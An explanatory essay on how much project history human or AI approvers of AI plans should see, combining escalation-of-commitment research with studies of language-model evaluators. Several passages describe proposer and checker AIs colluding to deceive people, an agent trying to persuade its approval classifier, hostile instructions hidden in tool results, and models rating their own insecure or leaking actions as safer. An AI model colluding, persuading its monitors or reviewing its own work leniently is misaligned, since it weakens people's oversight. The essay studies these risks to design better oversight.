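# How Much History Should Approvers of AI Plans See?

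## What is history-blind evaluation of AI plans?

History-blind evaluation means judging a proposed plan without the record of earlier rounds of the same project. It matters for AI systems that work in repeated rounds, called planning cycles. In each cycle, an AI component called the planner proposes a plan, an evaluator scores or criticises it, and an approver decides whether it goes ahead. The evaluator and approver can each be a person or an AI, and sometimes one person or AI does both jobs. Someone then carries the plan out, and the planner proposes the next one. The mandate, which is the goal and the limits that people approved at the start, applies to every cycle.

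Committees and budget officers have long worked roughly this way, usually with the project's file in front of them. A manager who sat through last year's meetings remembers them, whatever the agenda papers leave out. But an engineer can start an AI evaluator afresh every cycle and just as easily give it a single page as every log since the project began, so somebody has to choose how much history it sees.

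This choice already matters in practice, because people have begun to hand approvals to AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code that used to ask its user's permission before most actions. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its paid subscriptions have started in a mode where an automated classifier gives the approvals instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Much of that gap probably arises because most single commands are routine and a plan gives people more to object to. But the figures are also consistent with people examining a whole course of action more closely than a single step.

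### The planning cycle in Drexler's open agency model

*The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler's online essay about using AI for large and consequential tasks, clearly describes such a system. Drexler contrasts it with an older picture in which a single powerful agent holds its own goals, makes its own plans (possibly in secret) and acts on them. An open agency divides that work among separate roles. Generative models receive the goal as a prompt and produce a range of plans, most of which nobody uses. Independent critics compare the plans and help select one. Task-oriented agents carry it out in incremental actions, within schedules and budgets. Other systems monitor and evaluate the results, and their findings guide revisions to the plan.

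Drexler stresses that these are roles, and that one large model could fill several of them. He expects the safety benefit to come from separating the roles. A plan passed between components has to be in a form the next one can read, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Incremental action also limits the harm one bad choice can do. His examples of suitable work are building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug, each of which would take many cycles.

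Drexler's post does not say how much of those earlier cycles the critics should see. He counts reporting and auditing among the jobs to keep separate, so somebody in an open agency keeps a record, and the monitors could hardly guide a revision without one. He leaves the designer to decide whether a critic comparing this quarter's plans should read last quarter's.

Two readers who commented on the post raised related points, though neither was writing about records as such. One supposed that the models would be "queried context free", which would let the whole arrangement run in real time. The other warned that a system can drift somewhere unwelcome even when every component is well behaved, as a corporation made of good people can. A critic that receives no context is poorly placed to notice such drift.

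The phrase "history-blind" appears in an earlier work, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which observed that designers would naturally apply fixed copies of an AI system, with no memory, to one problem after another, and that the result would be "history-blind, single-move decisions". Drexler was concerned about collusion, in which the AI that proposes answers and the AI that checks them cooperate to deceive people. He listed shared histories and repeated decisions among the conditions that make collusion easier. As game theory shows, two parties who meet repeatedly can trade favours, which a critic with no memory cannot do. This is a reasonable argument for blindness, but it does not address the sunk-cost fallacy or what a blind critic would miss.

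### A procurement planner

Suppose a manufacturer buys one component from several suppliers and assigns the purchasing plan to an AI planner. Under its mandate, the planner must lower costs and keep deliveries on time, but only the board may decide to buy everything from one supplier (sole sourcing). Each quarter, the planner makes one proposal, a second AI scores it, and the head of purchasing approves or rejects it.

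One of the suppliers, Northfield, starts with 20% of the orders. Its prices are slightly lower than the others', so each quarter the planner proposes moving another 10% of total orders to Northfield. After eight quarters and eight approvals, Northfield holds 20 + (8 × 10) = 100% of the orders, and the company has a sole supplier even though the board never discussed having one.

Eight such steps make an incremental plan, which is a series of steps that are each acceptable alone but together reach an end nobody approved. The planner does not have to intend that end. A program that looks for the best price each quarter, without considering later quarters, would produce the same sequence.

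Meanwhile the company is paying for a software link between its ordering system and Northfield's, with a budget of $5 million. By the start of the sixth quarter, the company has spent $4 million of that, the link still loses orders, and each quarterly proposal includes a request for more money to finish it.

### What the record contains

The record is everything the company keeps from past cycles. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a paper on writing rules for what AI agents may do, defines a more formal version, an agent's execution path. This is a finite sequence of steps, *P* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ), where each step consists of a type, its input data and its output. The path also includes human approvals, so that a rule such as "no payment without a signature" can be checked against it. Whoever builds the system decides what counts as one step. For the purchasing planner, a step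 could be a single email or a whole quarter.

A list in order of time suits a program that checks rules. For deciding what an approver should read, it is more useful to sort the same material by kind, because an approver can have one kind without the others. The purchasing file at the start of the sixth quarter would sort like this:

| Part of the record | What the purchasing file holds |
|---|---|
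| Actions and their effects | Five moves of 10%, which took Northfield from 20% to 70% of orders; one rival has closed its production line for the component; the link loses about one order in ten |
| Money and time spent | $4 million of the link's $5 million, and fifteen months |
| The planner's forecasts and reasons | Five price comparisons, all accurate; five forecasts that the link would work by the next quarter, all wrong |
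| Past verdicts and their reasons | Five approvals by the head of purchasing, with notes such as "modest shift, better price" and "link nearly finished" |
| The evaluator's own earlier judgements | The scores that the evaluating AI gave to the first five proposals |

Past verdicts and the evaluator's own earlier judgements differ in who made them. A new head of purchasing can read a predecessor's approvals with some detachment, because their own reputation doesn't depend on them, while someone who wrote those approvals is defending a position. The two also differ in how easily a designer can remove them. A person remembers their own past judgements, so the only sure way to withhold them is to bring in somebody else. An AI evaluator's past judgements are in a stored file or in its input text, and an engineer can leave them out. Drexler included this kind of control among the tools for constraining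 AI systems. Developers can save a system's state at a checkpoint and restart from there, which limits what it retains.

The present state of the world is distinct from the record of past actions. An approver could learn from a current sales report that Northfield holds 70% of orders today, without opening the file. Past actions leave traces in the present, so even an approver with no record can sometimes infer part of it. How much they can infer depends on what the proposal mentions.

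### Blindness by degrees

History-blind evaluation is a matter of degree, because a designer can withhold any of the five parts and keep the rest. Researchers and companies have already built systems that withhold quite different amounts.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) is near the open end. It tests how well one AI can supervise another in a simulated back office. Before each action that the working agent could not undo, the supervisor receives the task, the agent's instructions, a list of its tools, everything it has done so far and the action it is about to take. The supervisor may let the action proceed or replace it with another, but it may step in only once per run. Breaking a run that would have succeeded and letting a mistake through both count against it. Under these rules, the history is useful because the supervisor has to judge where the run is heading as well as whether the next action looks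 wrong.

The overseer in *The Oversight Game* (2025), a study of when an AI agent should ask for oversight, sees much less history. Its prompt contains the task and the last three states, each cut to 80 characters, or about a dozen words. In the sixth quarter of the purchasing example, those states might show Northfield's share at 50%, 60% and 70%. If the share fell within the 80 characters, the overseer would see it rising, but not that it started at 20%. It would also miss most of the spending on the link.

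A designer can also remove history by type instead of by date. The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code reads only the user's messages and the commands that the agent issues. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the engineers remove the agent's own prose so that it cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. They remove the results of its commands because a web page or file may contain hidden hostile instructions. In terms of the table, the classifier keeps the actions and the nearest thing to a mandate, which is the user's messages setting out what the user wanted. It loses the planner's reasons and most of the actions' effects.

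Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this design. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. When the engineers put the agent's prose and the command results back in, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases where Claude had overstepped. When they instead removed the user's messages along with the prose and results, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. These results are weak evidence about procurement, because the set held only 52 cases, and they concern single commands in coding sessions, not quarterly plans. They do show that an approver can do better with less to read, and that what the designer removes matters as much as the amount.

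*StateAct* (2026), a system for AI agents that operate a computer, is further toward the blind end. When the main agent declares its task finished, an independent checker starts with the original instruction and access to the machine. It can inspect files and saved data but cannot edit them, and it never sees the agent's messages, its plan or its reasons for thinking that the work is done. The paper calls this "narration-blind". If the checker finds a gap, the agent goes back to fix it, for up to three rounds. The checker judges finished work rather than a proposal, but an approver's view could be restricted in the same way. For the purchasing file, the approver would see that Northfield has 70% of the orders and that the link loses some of them, but would not see the $4 million or that Northfield's share used to be 20%.

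The approver at the far end receives only the text of the current proposal. For the purchasing planner, that text might be one line: move 10% of orders to Northfield, at a lower price.

### Two approvers, two mistakes

Suppose the head of purchasing has the full record in the sixth quarter and has to decide whether to finish the link. Finishing it would take the last $1 million. The engineers put the chance of success at one in four, and a working link would save $2 million. The expected saving is therefore 0.25 × $2 million = $500,000, which is less than the $1 million needed to finish, so the company should stop. The $4 million is left out of the calculation because it is a sunk cost, which the company cannot recover whatever it decides.

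But it is on the first page of the file, along with five approvals signed by the head of purchasing. Stopping now means telling the board that the money bought nothing, so an approver in that position may well find it easy to grant the last million. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, which means continuing a failing course because of earlier decisions, beliefs or spending. They have run many experiments to find out how strong this tendency is.

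The same file also contains the best evidence against the link: five forecasts of success and five failures. An approver who sees none of the record avoids the temptation but also loses that evidence. If a planner that has been wrong five times then promises a working link by next quarter, the promise will look as good as it did the first time. So hiding the whole record is not obviously the cure, even for the failing link.

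For the orders, though, an approver who sees only "move 10%" gets the same small, sensible request eight times. The price is lower each time, and no single request mentions sole sourcing. Showing the current share as well would help, since the eighth quarter's proposal would read "from 90% to 100%" and the approver could send it to the board. But by then the other suppliers have had nearly two years to find different customers or close their lines, and the board may have little left to decide. The first seven steps break no rule in the mandate, and only an approver who compares them can tell that they lead to sole sourcing.

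The two problems also make each other worse. As more orders go to Northfield, a working link would save more, which strengthens the case for another payment. Each payment then makes it seem odder to send orders anywhere else.

Approvers who know a plan's history may keep approving a failing course because so much has already gone into it, but without that history they may approve a series of individually harmless steps that lead to an outcome only the board had the right to choose.

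## Does knowing the past make people keep approving failing plans?

Knowing the past often makes people keep approving failing plans, although the strength of this tendency varies between experiments. The money already spent may matter less than people suppose. Psychologists and management researchers have studied the question since the 1970s, mostly by giving students or managers an imaginary company, letting one of its projects go wrong, and then asking for a second decision. The participants are in roughly the same position as the head of purchasing deciding whether to finish the software link.

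Some of those participants had chosen the project themselves. Others had only read the forecast for it, and a few had not seen it before. A designer could put an approver in any of these positions, so it matters which of them produces the bias.

### Staw's investment experiment

The research began when Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive handing out research money at a company with two divisions. Some students chose which division would get the money, learned whether it had done well or badly in the years that followed, and then divided a second sum between the two divisions. The other students made only the second decision, after reading that somebody else had made the first. Staw could therefore compare how students responded to good and bad results when the first choice was their own and when it was another person's.

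The students gave the originally chosen division the most money when they had picked it themselves and it had failed. Staw attributed this to self-justification. Giving up on the division would mean admitting a mistake, while investing more might still prove the first investment right.

Everyone in the experiment knew about the first investment and how it had turned out, and the only difference was who had made it. If Staw's explanation is right, the harm comes from having a past decision to defend, and knowing the past does little harm by itself. A company could then show the whole file to a new head of purchasing and expect a sound judgement about the link.

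Another explanation also fits this result. Students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, while many of those who inherited someone else's choice would have preferred the other. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008), in *Preference-based escalation*, reinterpreted the effect of responsibility as the effect of having preferred an option from the start. If they are right, a new head of purchasing who likes the idea of the link could keep paying for it just as the old one did.

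Other researchers have not always reproduced the effect. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated the condition in which Staw had seen the most escalation, where participants made a choice themselves and then got bad news, and found none. Some participants cut the failed division's funding and others split the money about evenly. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results each increased escalation, but people also escalated without them. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people, about 50% more than Staw, and found no escalation. Their participants put more money into whichever project looked more promising.

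The more recent *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), for which the researchers registered their plans in advance, found partial support for Staw's result. FORRT, an open-science group that keeps a public record of replications, lists two of Staw's experiment in its *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. It classes the one by Białek and colleagues as a failure and the one by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) as mixed. The second study examined whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation.

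Staw's effect appears in some experiments but not in others, so nobody should build an approval process on it alone. The task may be part of the problem. The students had no figures showing whether the second investment would pay off, and a struggling division may well need research money more than a thriving one does, so we can't tell which students made a mistake. To show bias, an experiment needs a case in which continuing is clearly the worse choice.

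### Executives and a failing product

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, came closer to such a case. They asked senior executives whether to keep or stop a new product that had failed after launch. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006), which used a very similar case, reports some of the figures. Depending on the condition, between 45% and 100% of the managers kept the product. When the researchers gave 20 academic experts the financial information from the second decision, all 20 stopped it.

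Boulding and colleagues then tested five decision aids. Better information did not reduce the bias much. Asking executives at launch to set their own rule for when to stop didn't help much either, and some of them ignored the rule when the time came. Committing them at launch to a ready-made rule worked better, and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop worked slightly better than that.

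None of these aids removed the bias completely. The researchers compared them with a control condition in which 14 of 41 managers kept the product, and commitment stayed above that level with every aid. Even in the control condition, those 14 managers kept a product that all 20 academics would have dropped. Some of the persistence in these experiments therefore probably comes from people who read the figures differently, or badly, and would have done so with no history at all.

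Better information had only a weak effect on escalation, so adding to the approver's file may not cure it. These executives already had the bad news. A clearer report on the link's failures might likewise do little to sway a head of purchasing who believes in the link.

### Three ways the past can bias a decision

A new decider differs from the old one in at least two ways. The new decider has no earlier decision to defend, and may never have formed a favourable opinion of the project. Biyalogorsky and colleagues designed their experiment to find out which of these differences matters, and they distinguished three ways the past could affect the present decision.

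They called one route decision involvement inertia. A head of purchasing reads the evidence correctly and accepts that the link will probably never work, but pays anyway, perhaps because stopping would be embarrassing or because a last gamble feels better than a certain loss. In decision involvement distortion, having signed the earlier approvals changes how the head of purchasing reads the evidence, so that losing one order in ten begins to look like a temporary early problem. Belief inertia distortion can affect even people who never signed an approval. Someone who once read the business case for the link and found it convincing keeps giving it too much weight after the results are in.

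If approvers keep backing a failing plan because they were involved in it earlier, replacing them should help, even if the replacements read the full history. But if the cause is what they believed about the plan early on, a replacement who studies the original business case could develop the same bias.

#### The valve company

The experiment had 142 participants. About two-thirds were full-time business students and the rest were midlevel managers studying mid-career. All had been taught some decision making. They read about a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved valve for controlling truck emissions. In a report, an analyst forecast a good profit and explained that success depended mostly on market share (70%), and less on a rival's response (22%) and market growth (8%).

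High-involvement participants decided whether to launch. They learned that a success would put them on the fast track to senior management, and those who launched became the valve's brand manager. Low-involvement participants gave anonymous opinions to a boss who made the decision. In the story, they then spent two years on a different project before the company called them back.

Everyone then received the results. The market had grown faster than expected, and the sales force was happy with the valve. But the valve's market share was well below forecast because of a production problem that nobody could correct. The company could sell the machinery for a guaranteed sum, substantially more than the analyst now expected the valve to earn, so on those figures the right decision was to sell.

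The researchers left out 12 people who had not launched the valve or, judging by their forecasts, would not have. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52%) kept it.

#### Separating belief from involvement

People who had launched the valve were more likely to keep it, as Staw would have predicted. The harder job was to find out whether involvement or belief was responsible, because people who launch a product also tend to believe in it. The researchers therefore measured each person's beliefs before and after the bad news, and modelled how those beliefs changed. For each market factor, such as market share, their equation in simplified notation was:

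*F*₂ = *aN* + *bF*₁ + *cS*₁

*F*₁ and *F*₂ are the person's ratings of the factor before the launch and after the results. *N* is the new information about the factor, and *S*₁ is the person's overall belief, before the launch, that the valve would succeed. A sensible person uses the new information and the earlier rating, weighting each by its reliability, so *a* and *b* can be positive. But *c* should be zero, because someone who has already taken account of their earlier estimate of market share learns nothing more about it from their general enthusiasm for the valve.

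If involvement distorts beliefs, these coefficients should differ between the people who launched the valve and those who did not. They did not differ significantly for any of the three market factors. If early beliefs distort later ones, *c* should be above zero in both groups, and it was for market share and market growth. It was close to zero for the rival's response, which is a useful check because participants had received no news about that response for their early beliefs to distort.

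Participants also changed their minds about which factors mattered. Nothing they were told suggested that market share had become less important, yet people who rated a factor lower after the results also gave it less weight. On average, each one-point fall on a nine-point rating scale went with a fall of about 2.2 points out of 100 in the factor's importance. An approver could do the same with the link, by deciding that lost orders were never the main concern.

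Finally, participants seem to have counted their early optimism twice. A person can form a new overall opinion by adjusting the old one for new information, or by adding up fresh opinions about each factor. Either method is reasonable on its own, but the fresh opinions already include whatever was useful in the old ones. Participants' new overall opinions depended on both their old overall opinions and their fresh opinions about the factors, so their early optimism affected the result directly and again through the factors.

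Counting an early belief twice can lead an approver to the wrong decision even after they have seen all the bad news and updated on it. Suppose the head of purchasing began with odds of 4 to 1 that the link would work, and that its poor results are 12 times as likely if the link is hopeless as they are if it can be made to work. Counting the early belief once gives odds of 4 to 12, a one-in-four chance, which matches the engineers' estimate. Counting it twice gives 16 to 12, or about 57%. A working link saves $2 million, so the double counting raises the expected saving from $500,000 to about $1.14 million, and the head of purchasing wrongly approves the last $1 million payment.

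#### How strong is the result?

The researchers concluded that biased beliefs drove the escalation and that involvement was not necessary for it. The evidence about beliefs is fairly good and appears in the ratings, the importance weights and the overall opinions. The estimate for market share is weaker than the others, however, and is significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test. A nine-point rating is also a crude measure of beliefs about market share, so some of the apparent effect of general enthusiasm might be due to sensible beliefs that the rating did not capture.

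The evidence against an effect of involvement is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Among people who ended up with the same beliefs, launching the valve had no statistically significant effect on the decision to keep it (*p* = .12). If launching had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in eight. But the published coefficient implies that launching the valve slightly more than doubled the odds of keeping it, and the uncertainty around that estimate runs from a slight reduction in the odds to a sixfold increase. Only 39 people in the low-involvement group were left in the analysis.

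Those 39 also had some involvement in the decision. In a separate check, 59 students rated how responsible they felt on a nine-point scale, averaging 5.1 for the low-involvement version of the task and 7.2 for the high-involvement version. An experiment that compares moderate with strong responsibility can easily miss the effect of having none. Biyalogorsky and colleagues did not find that people responsible for a project judge later evidence about it more favourably, but some other experiments have. The safest reading is that a favourable early belief is enough to cause escalation, and that having made the decision may add to it.

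### How new does a new approver have to be?

Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend giving the decision to "someone with no prior beliefs about the project". This is stricter than requiring a new person, because it also excludes a colleague who sat in on the planning meetings and a successor who has read the original business case and agreed with it. In practice, an incoming head of purchasing should judge the link before reading most of the file.

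The experiment did not test this advice, because every participant read the favourable forecast and formed an opinion before seeing the results. The closest evidence comes from the 20 academics in the earlier study, who all stopped the product. But they were experts in the subject as well as new to the case, so we can't tell how much of their good judgement came from having no earlier commitment. A cleaner test would take similar managers, show the original forecast to a random half, and give all of them the same results.

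Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite a study of commercial lending by McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), which found that handing a troubled loan to a different decision maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. This matches what the executives did in 1997. It also makes the laboratory findings more credible, because lenders have real money at stake and their borrowers' accounts are more complicated than a business-school case.

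Both results make sense if early beliefs cause much of the harm. A newcomer usually gets a file, which usually opens with the reasons for starting the project. Other people can also give a newcomer a stake in it. Someone trained and promoted by the previous head of purchasing may be reluctant to call that person's main project a failure, and the board may have made its hopes for the link clear at the interview.

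Keeping the original evaluation from the newcomer can also withhold useful information, which is why the term *bF*₁ belongs in the updating equation. The company's first study of the link may have measured how many orders pass between the two firms and what each lost order costs, and five quarters of bad software do not make those measurements wrong. An approver who never sees the study avoids the bias in *c* but also loses the knowledge in *b*. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much of the study's information would now be harder to get another way.

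A new approver will also soon form beliefs about the project, because somebody has to explain it, and in a planning cycle the planner explains it first. If the planner's proposal begins with an optimistic account of the link, the approver may form the favourable belief that the company wanted to avoid. An AI evaluator that starts without history each quarter could form that belief every time. The experiments do not show how serious this problem is, because their participants read a balanced report from an analyst who had no interest in continuing, whereas most proposals come from somebody who wants approval.

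### When persisting is sensible

Several researchers have argued that much of what others call escalation may not be a mistake. Many of the famous examples, such as the Vietnam War, are chosen because they ended badly. When a project looks just as hopeless midway but later succeeds, people are more likely to cite it as an example of determination. Looking only at the failures makes persistence seem worse than it is.

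The early experiments have a similar weakness. Biyalogorsky and colleagues explain that Northcraft and Wolf, Heath, and Camerer and Weber all criticized most studies for lacking a clear standard for the right decision. To show that somebody is wrong to continue, a researcher has to tell them what further investment will cost and what it will earn. Otherwise participants have to guess, and a guess in favour of continuing proves little. These critics concluded that a large body of research offered little evidence of bias. The finding by Białek and colleagues that participants backed the more promising projects fits this criticism well.

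Ignoring sunk costs can also favor continuing. Suppose the engineers put the link's chance of success at three in four instead of one in four. The expected saving would be 0.75 × $2 million = $1.5 million, and finishing would still cost $1 million. Starting the link was a bad decision, because the company would spend $5 million in total to save $2 million, but it should still pay to finish. An approver who stopped because the whole project had lost money would be making the sunk-cost error in reverse. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, acknowledged that people can often recoup their losses after a setback by committing more resources, and saw this as part of why they get locked in.

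It can be worth spending a little to test a project even when paying to finish it without a test would lose money on average. Suppose the link has the same one-in-four chance of working, and a $100,000 trial would show for certain whether it can. Three times in four, the trial would show that it can't, and the company would stop. Otherwise, the company would pay $1 million to finish the link and save $2 million. The expected gain is 0.25 × $1 million − $100,000 = $150,000. To an outsider, though, paying for the trial would look just like wasting more money on the project.

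An approver has to know some history to judge such a request. A planner could describe every quarterly payment as a trial, and only the record would show that the previous five trials had settled nothing. The record can also justify trust. The purchasing planner's five price comparisons were all accurate, so a sixth deserves more trust than one from a planner with no history. Treating every use of the past as a bias would discard this evidence.

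The valve experiment answers much of this criticism. Its participants knew that they could sell the machinery for clearly more than the analyst expected the valve to earn, and they could not run a cheap trial. Perhaps some of them distrusted the analyst or thought that a growing market might rescue the product. But over half kept the valve, and the measured errors in their beliefs plausibly explain why. The critics are right that persistence is often sensible and that early studies could not distinguish sensible persistence from mistaken persistence, but they have not shown that persisting is sensible when stopping is clearly expected to bring in more money.

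All of these experiments end after the second decision, which limits how well they apply to planning cycles, since the purchasing planner comes back every quarter. Studies with several rounds have found mixed results, with people sometimes escalating at first and then pulling back as the bad news repeats. A bias seen once therefore won't necessarily grow with every cycle.

### Which parts of the record carry the bias

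Neither Staw's experiment nor the valve experiment varied how much the company had already spent, so their main comparisons cannot show that seeing a large sum makes people continue, though that is the usual explanation. Other experiments have described the same project with and without an earlier investment, and more people chose to invest when money had already been spent. In some of those, however, the project with the earlier investment was also closer to completion, which can be a good reason to continue.

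Being nearly finished can also be a bad reason to continue. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), who studied information technology projects and found that the best explanation for escalation was a "completion effect", in which people aim to finish the project instead of making money. For the link, that would suggest that the words "link nearly finished" in the approval note, rather than the $4 million, encourage people to keep approving it. The note contains no evidence that the link will work, and it makes the remaining million sound small.

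The best-supported cause of continued approval is the favourable early forecast, together with any opinion the approver formed on reading it. The original business case for the link is therefore a risk, and so are the scores that the evaluating AI gave to the early proposals, if anybody shows it those scores again. The evidence against showing past approvals is weaker. Signing an approval may bias the signer, as Staw thought, but the valve experiment could not confirm a separate effect. For a reader who did not sign, the main danger is probably picking up somebody else's optimism from the reasons attached to the approvals.

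The record of actions and their effects looks much safer to show. Knowing that the link loses one order in ten gives approvers a reason to stop, and none of these experiments suggests that withholding bad results would improve anyone's judgement. Executives do tend to underuse such results, as the disappointing effect of better information showed in 1997, but that doesn't mean the results mislead them.

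The planner's five failed forecasts for the link are harder to classify, because they are useful evidence against a sixth but also the kind of early optimism that stays in an approver's mind.

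## Do AI evaluators keep approving for the same reasons?

Language models do not seem to defend their past decisions the way Staw thought people do. In most experiments, telling a model that it made an earlier choice has changed its next decision very little. But models are lenient about work they produced earlier in the same conversation, and their approvals tend to follow the verdicts attached to similar past cases.

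A language model has no memory between calls. Each call gives it a block of text, known as its context, in which markers separate the user's messages from the model's earlier replies. An engineer could keep one long conversation going with the purchasing evaluator, so that its first five scores remain in the context as its own replies. Or the engineer could start a new conversation each quarter and put the same five scores in a file inside the user's message. Some experiments suggest that the model would judge differently in the two cases, even if the wording were identical.

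### Staw's task with a language model

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated Staw's experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini and then ran three variations on it, with 6,500 trials in total. In the version closest to Staw's, the first investment was $10 million, and the model then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

After bad results, the model gave the original division an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the first choice itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, it gave more than $14 million in both cases. The model gave the division less money after failure, and slightly less still when the failed choice was its own, which is the opposite of what Staw found.

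The comparison has some flaws. When the model had made the first choice, the prompt added that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement, which might make any model more careful. The researchers also kept Staw's setting, including the years 1967 and 1972, and the model's training text probably includes many accounts of that experiment and the mistake it is supposed to expose.

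*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the label on a sunk-cost task, its subject matter and the persona that the model adopted. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect in nine of twelve conditions and almost none in the other three, so recognising a famous experiment probably doesn't fully explain the result. But one model's result is weak evidence about another's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapted a task that measures how far people persist with goals they should drop. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did, while other models ranged from one extreme to the other.

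An older study tested the effect of authorship without the pressure of being watched. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases. For escalation, each model read about a past decision and evidence that it had been wrong, then stated from 0% to 100% how strongly it intended to change the decision. One version attributed the decision to the model and the other to somebody else. GPT-4o scored 0.12, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the greatest possible bias. A model would score about 0.12 if it put its intention to change at 50% for someone else's decision and 44% for its own. GPT-4o scored 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to whatever number came first.

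Warning a model about such biases may not help. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused these tests on three models and found shifts of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points for a group of judgement biases that includes sunk cost. Instructions meant to reduce the biases made the answers slightly less accurate. The figures cover the whole group, so they do not show how a warning would affect sunk-cost reasoning alone.

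### The adviser that backed almost nothing

In another of their studies, Barkett and colleagues gave o4-mini a role closer to an approver's. A vice-president had already invested in one division and now proposed either to reinvest there or to switch to the other division. The model, which had played no part in the first decision, gave its advice. The researchers ran 500 trials of each combination:

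| Results so far | The vice-president's plan | Published "support rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest | 5.6% |
| Good | Switch | 85.8% |
| Bad | Reinvest | 0% |
| Bad | Switch | 12.6% |

It is unclear what "support" means in these results. In some places the paper uses it to mean agreeing with the vice-president's plan. Under that definition, the model usually agreed to abandon a division that was doing well but seldom agreed to abandon one that was doing badly, which makes little sense and conflicts with how the same model divided the $20 million. Elsewhere the paper uses "support" to mean favouring more money for the original division. Under that definition, the model opposed the vice-president almost every time when results were good, whichever plan was proposed. The paper's overall figure of 26% support for escalation averages all four rows, so its meaning is also unclear.

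On either reading, when results were bad, the model never backed the vice-president's plan to reinvest. But if "support" means agreement, it also turned down the sensible switch about seven times in eight. An approver that rejects nearly everything will never escalate, but it isn't much use. The prompt mentioned worried senior managers only when results were bad, which could have made the model wary of any plan.

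### Pairs of models and an invented career

Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of the model discuss the second investment over three rounds of messages after bad results. When one copy made the decision and the other only advised, the pair escalated in 46.2% of trials. When they decided together as equals, they escalated in 99.2%. If this finding is right, a panel of AI approvers could be worse than a single one.

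The published numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. The results table gives the average share of money that went to one of the divisions as 0.462 for the unequal pairs and 0.992 for the equal ones. Both figures are identical to the escalation rates. The table also gives an overall average of 0.487, but the two groups are nearly the same size, so those averages should combine to about 0.73. For the model working alone, the researchers reported average sums rather than escalation rates, so it is unclear how much the discussion added.

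In their last study, the model played a vice-president who had championed a now failing division for over twenty years. The character owned stock options tied to that division, feared for his job, was getting divorced and had a child's college tuition to pay. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

This shows that o4-mini will put money into a failing division under some conditions, but not which part of the story was responsible, because no version left out the personal stake. For someone with those stock options, funding the division might be selfish rather than mistaken. A model playing a character with everything at stake in one division may simply be playing the part well. Engineers would rarely include a detail like a divorce in an approver's instructions, but they do write role descriptions. An evaluator told to act as the executive who brought Northfield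 in might also take on that executive's loyalties.

### Judging work in the same conversation

None of these experiments asked a model to judge something it had actually produced. Having produced the work seems to matter more than being told about a past choice. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, perform tasks and then rate their own work. The researchers kept the work the same and changed where it appeared. The model rated it in the same reply, in answer to a follow-up question, or, as a baseline, in a new conversation where the user presented it.

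In one task, a model wrote patches, which are changes to a program, and rated how likely each was to be correct. Running the program's tests showed which patches worked. Given one working patch and one faulty patch chosen at random, the model rated the working one higher 99% of the time when it gave ratings in a new conversation, 92% when it was asked for them in a follow-up question, and 89% when it wrote and rated each patch in a single reply. Its mistakes were mostly overrating faulty patches, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

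The researchers also planted comments in some code that led models to write insecure patches, then asked models whether to approve the patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more did not reliably help.

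Stating who wrote a patch had little effect. Ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. Presenting another model's work as the model's own earlier reply also had little effect in the patch task, where the ratings still put 99% of pairs in the right order. The model was most lenient when it had actually written the work and the work also appeared as its earlier reply.

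There were exceptions. In some simulated computer tasks, ratings shifted even though the model had not chosen the action. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research, reported that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers had made them click it. But seven of the ten models, on average, rated essays they had not written as more harmful when the essays were presented as their own.

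The finding would apply most directly to the purchasing company if one model proposed a move to Northfield and then scored it in the same conversation. But the company's evaluator is a separate AI that writes verdicts, not proposals. The finding does not establish whether a model is as lenient about its old verdicts as it is about its old patches.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports an experiment in which models answered a question, received advice and answered again. They changed their minds 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% of the time when it was hidden. An evaluator that can see its earlier approval might similarly be less likely to withdraw it. But the experiment compared only visible and hidden answers, so it does not show whether giving an evaluator its history in a file would do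 less harm than giving it in a conversation.

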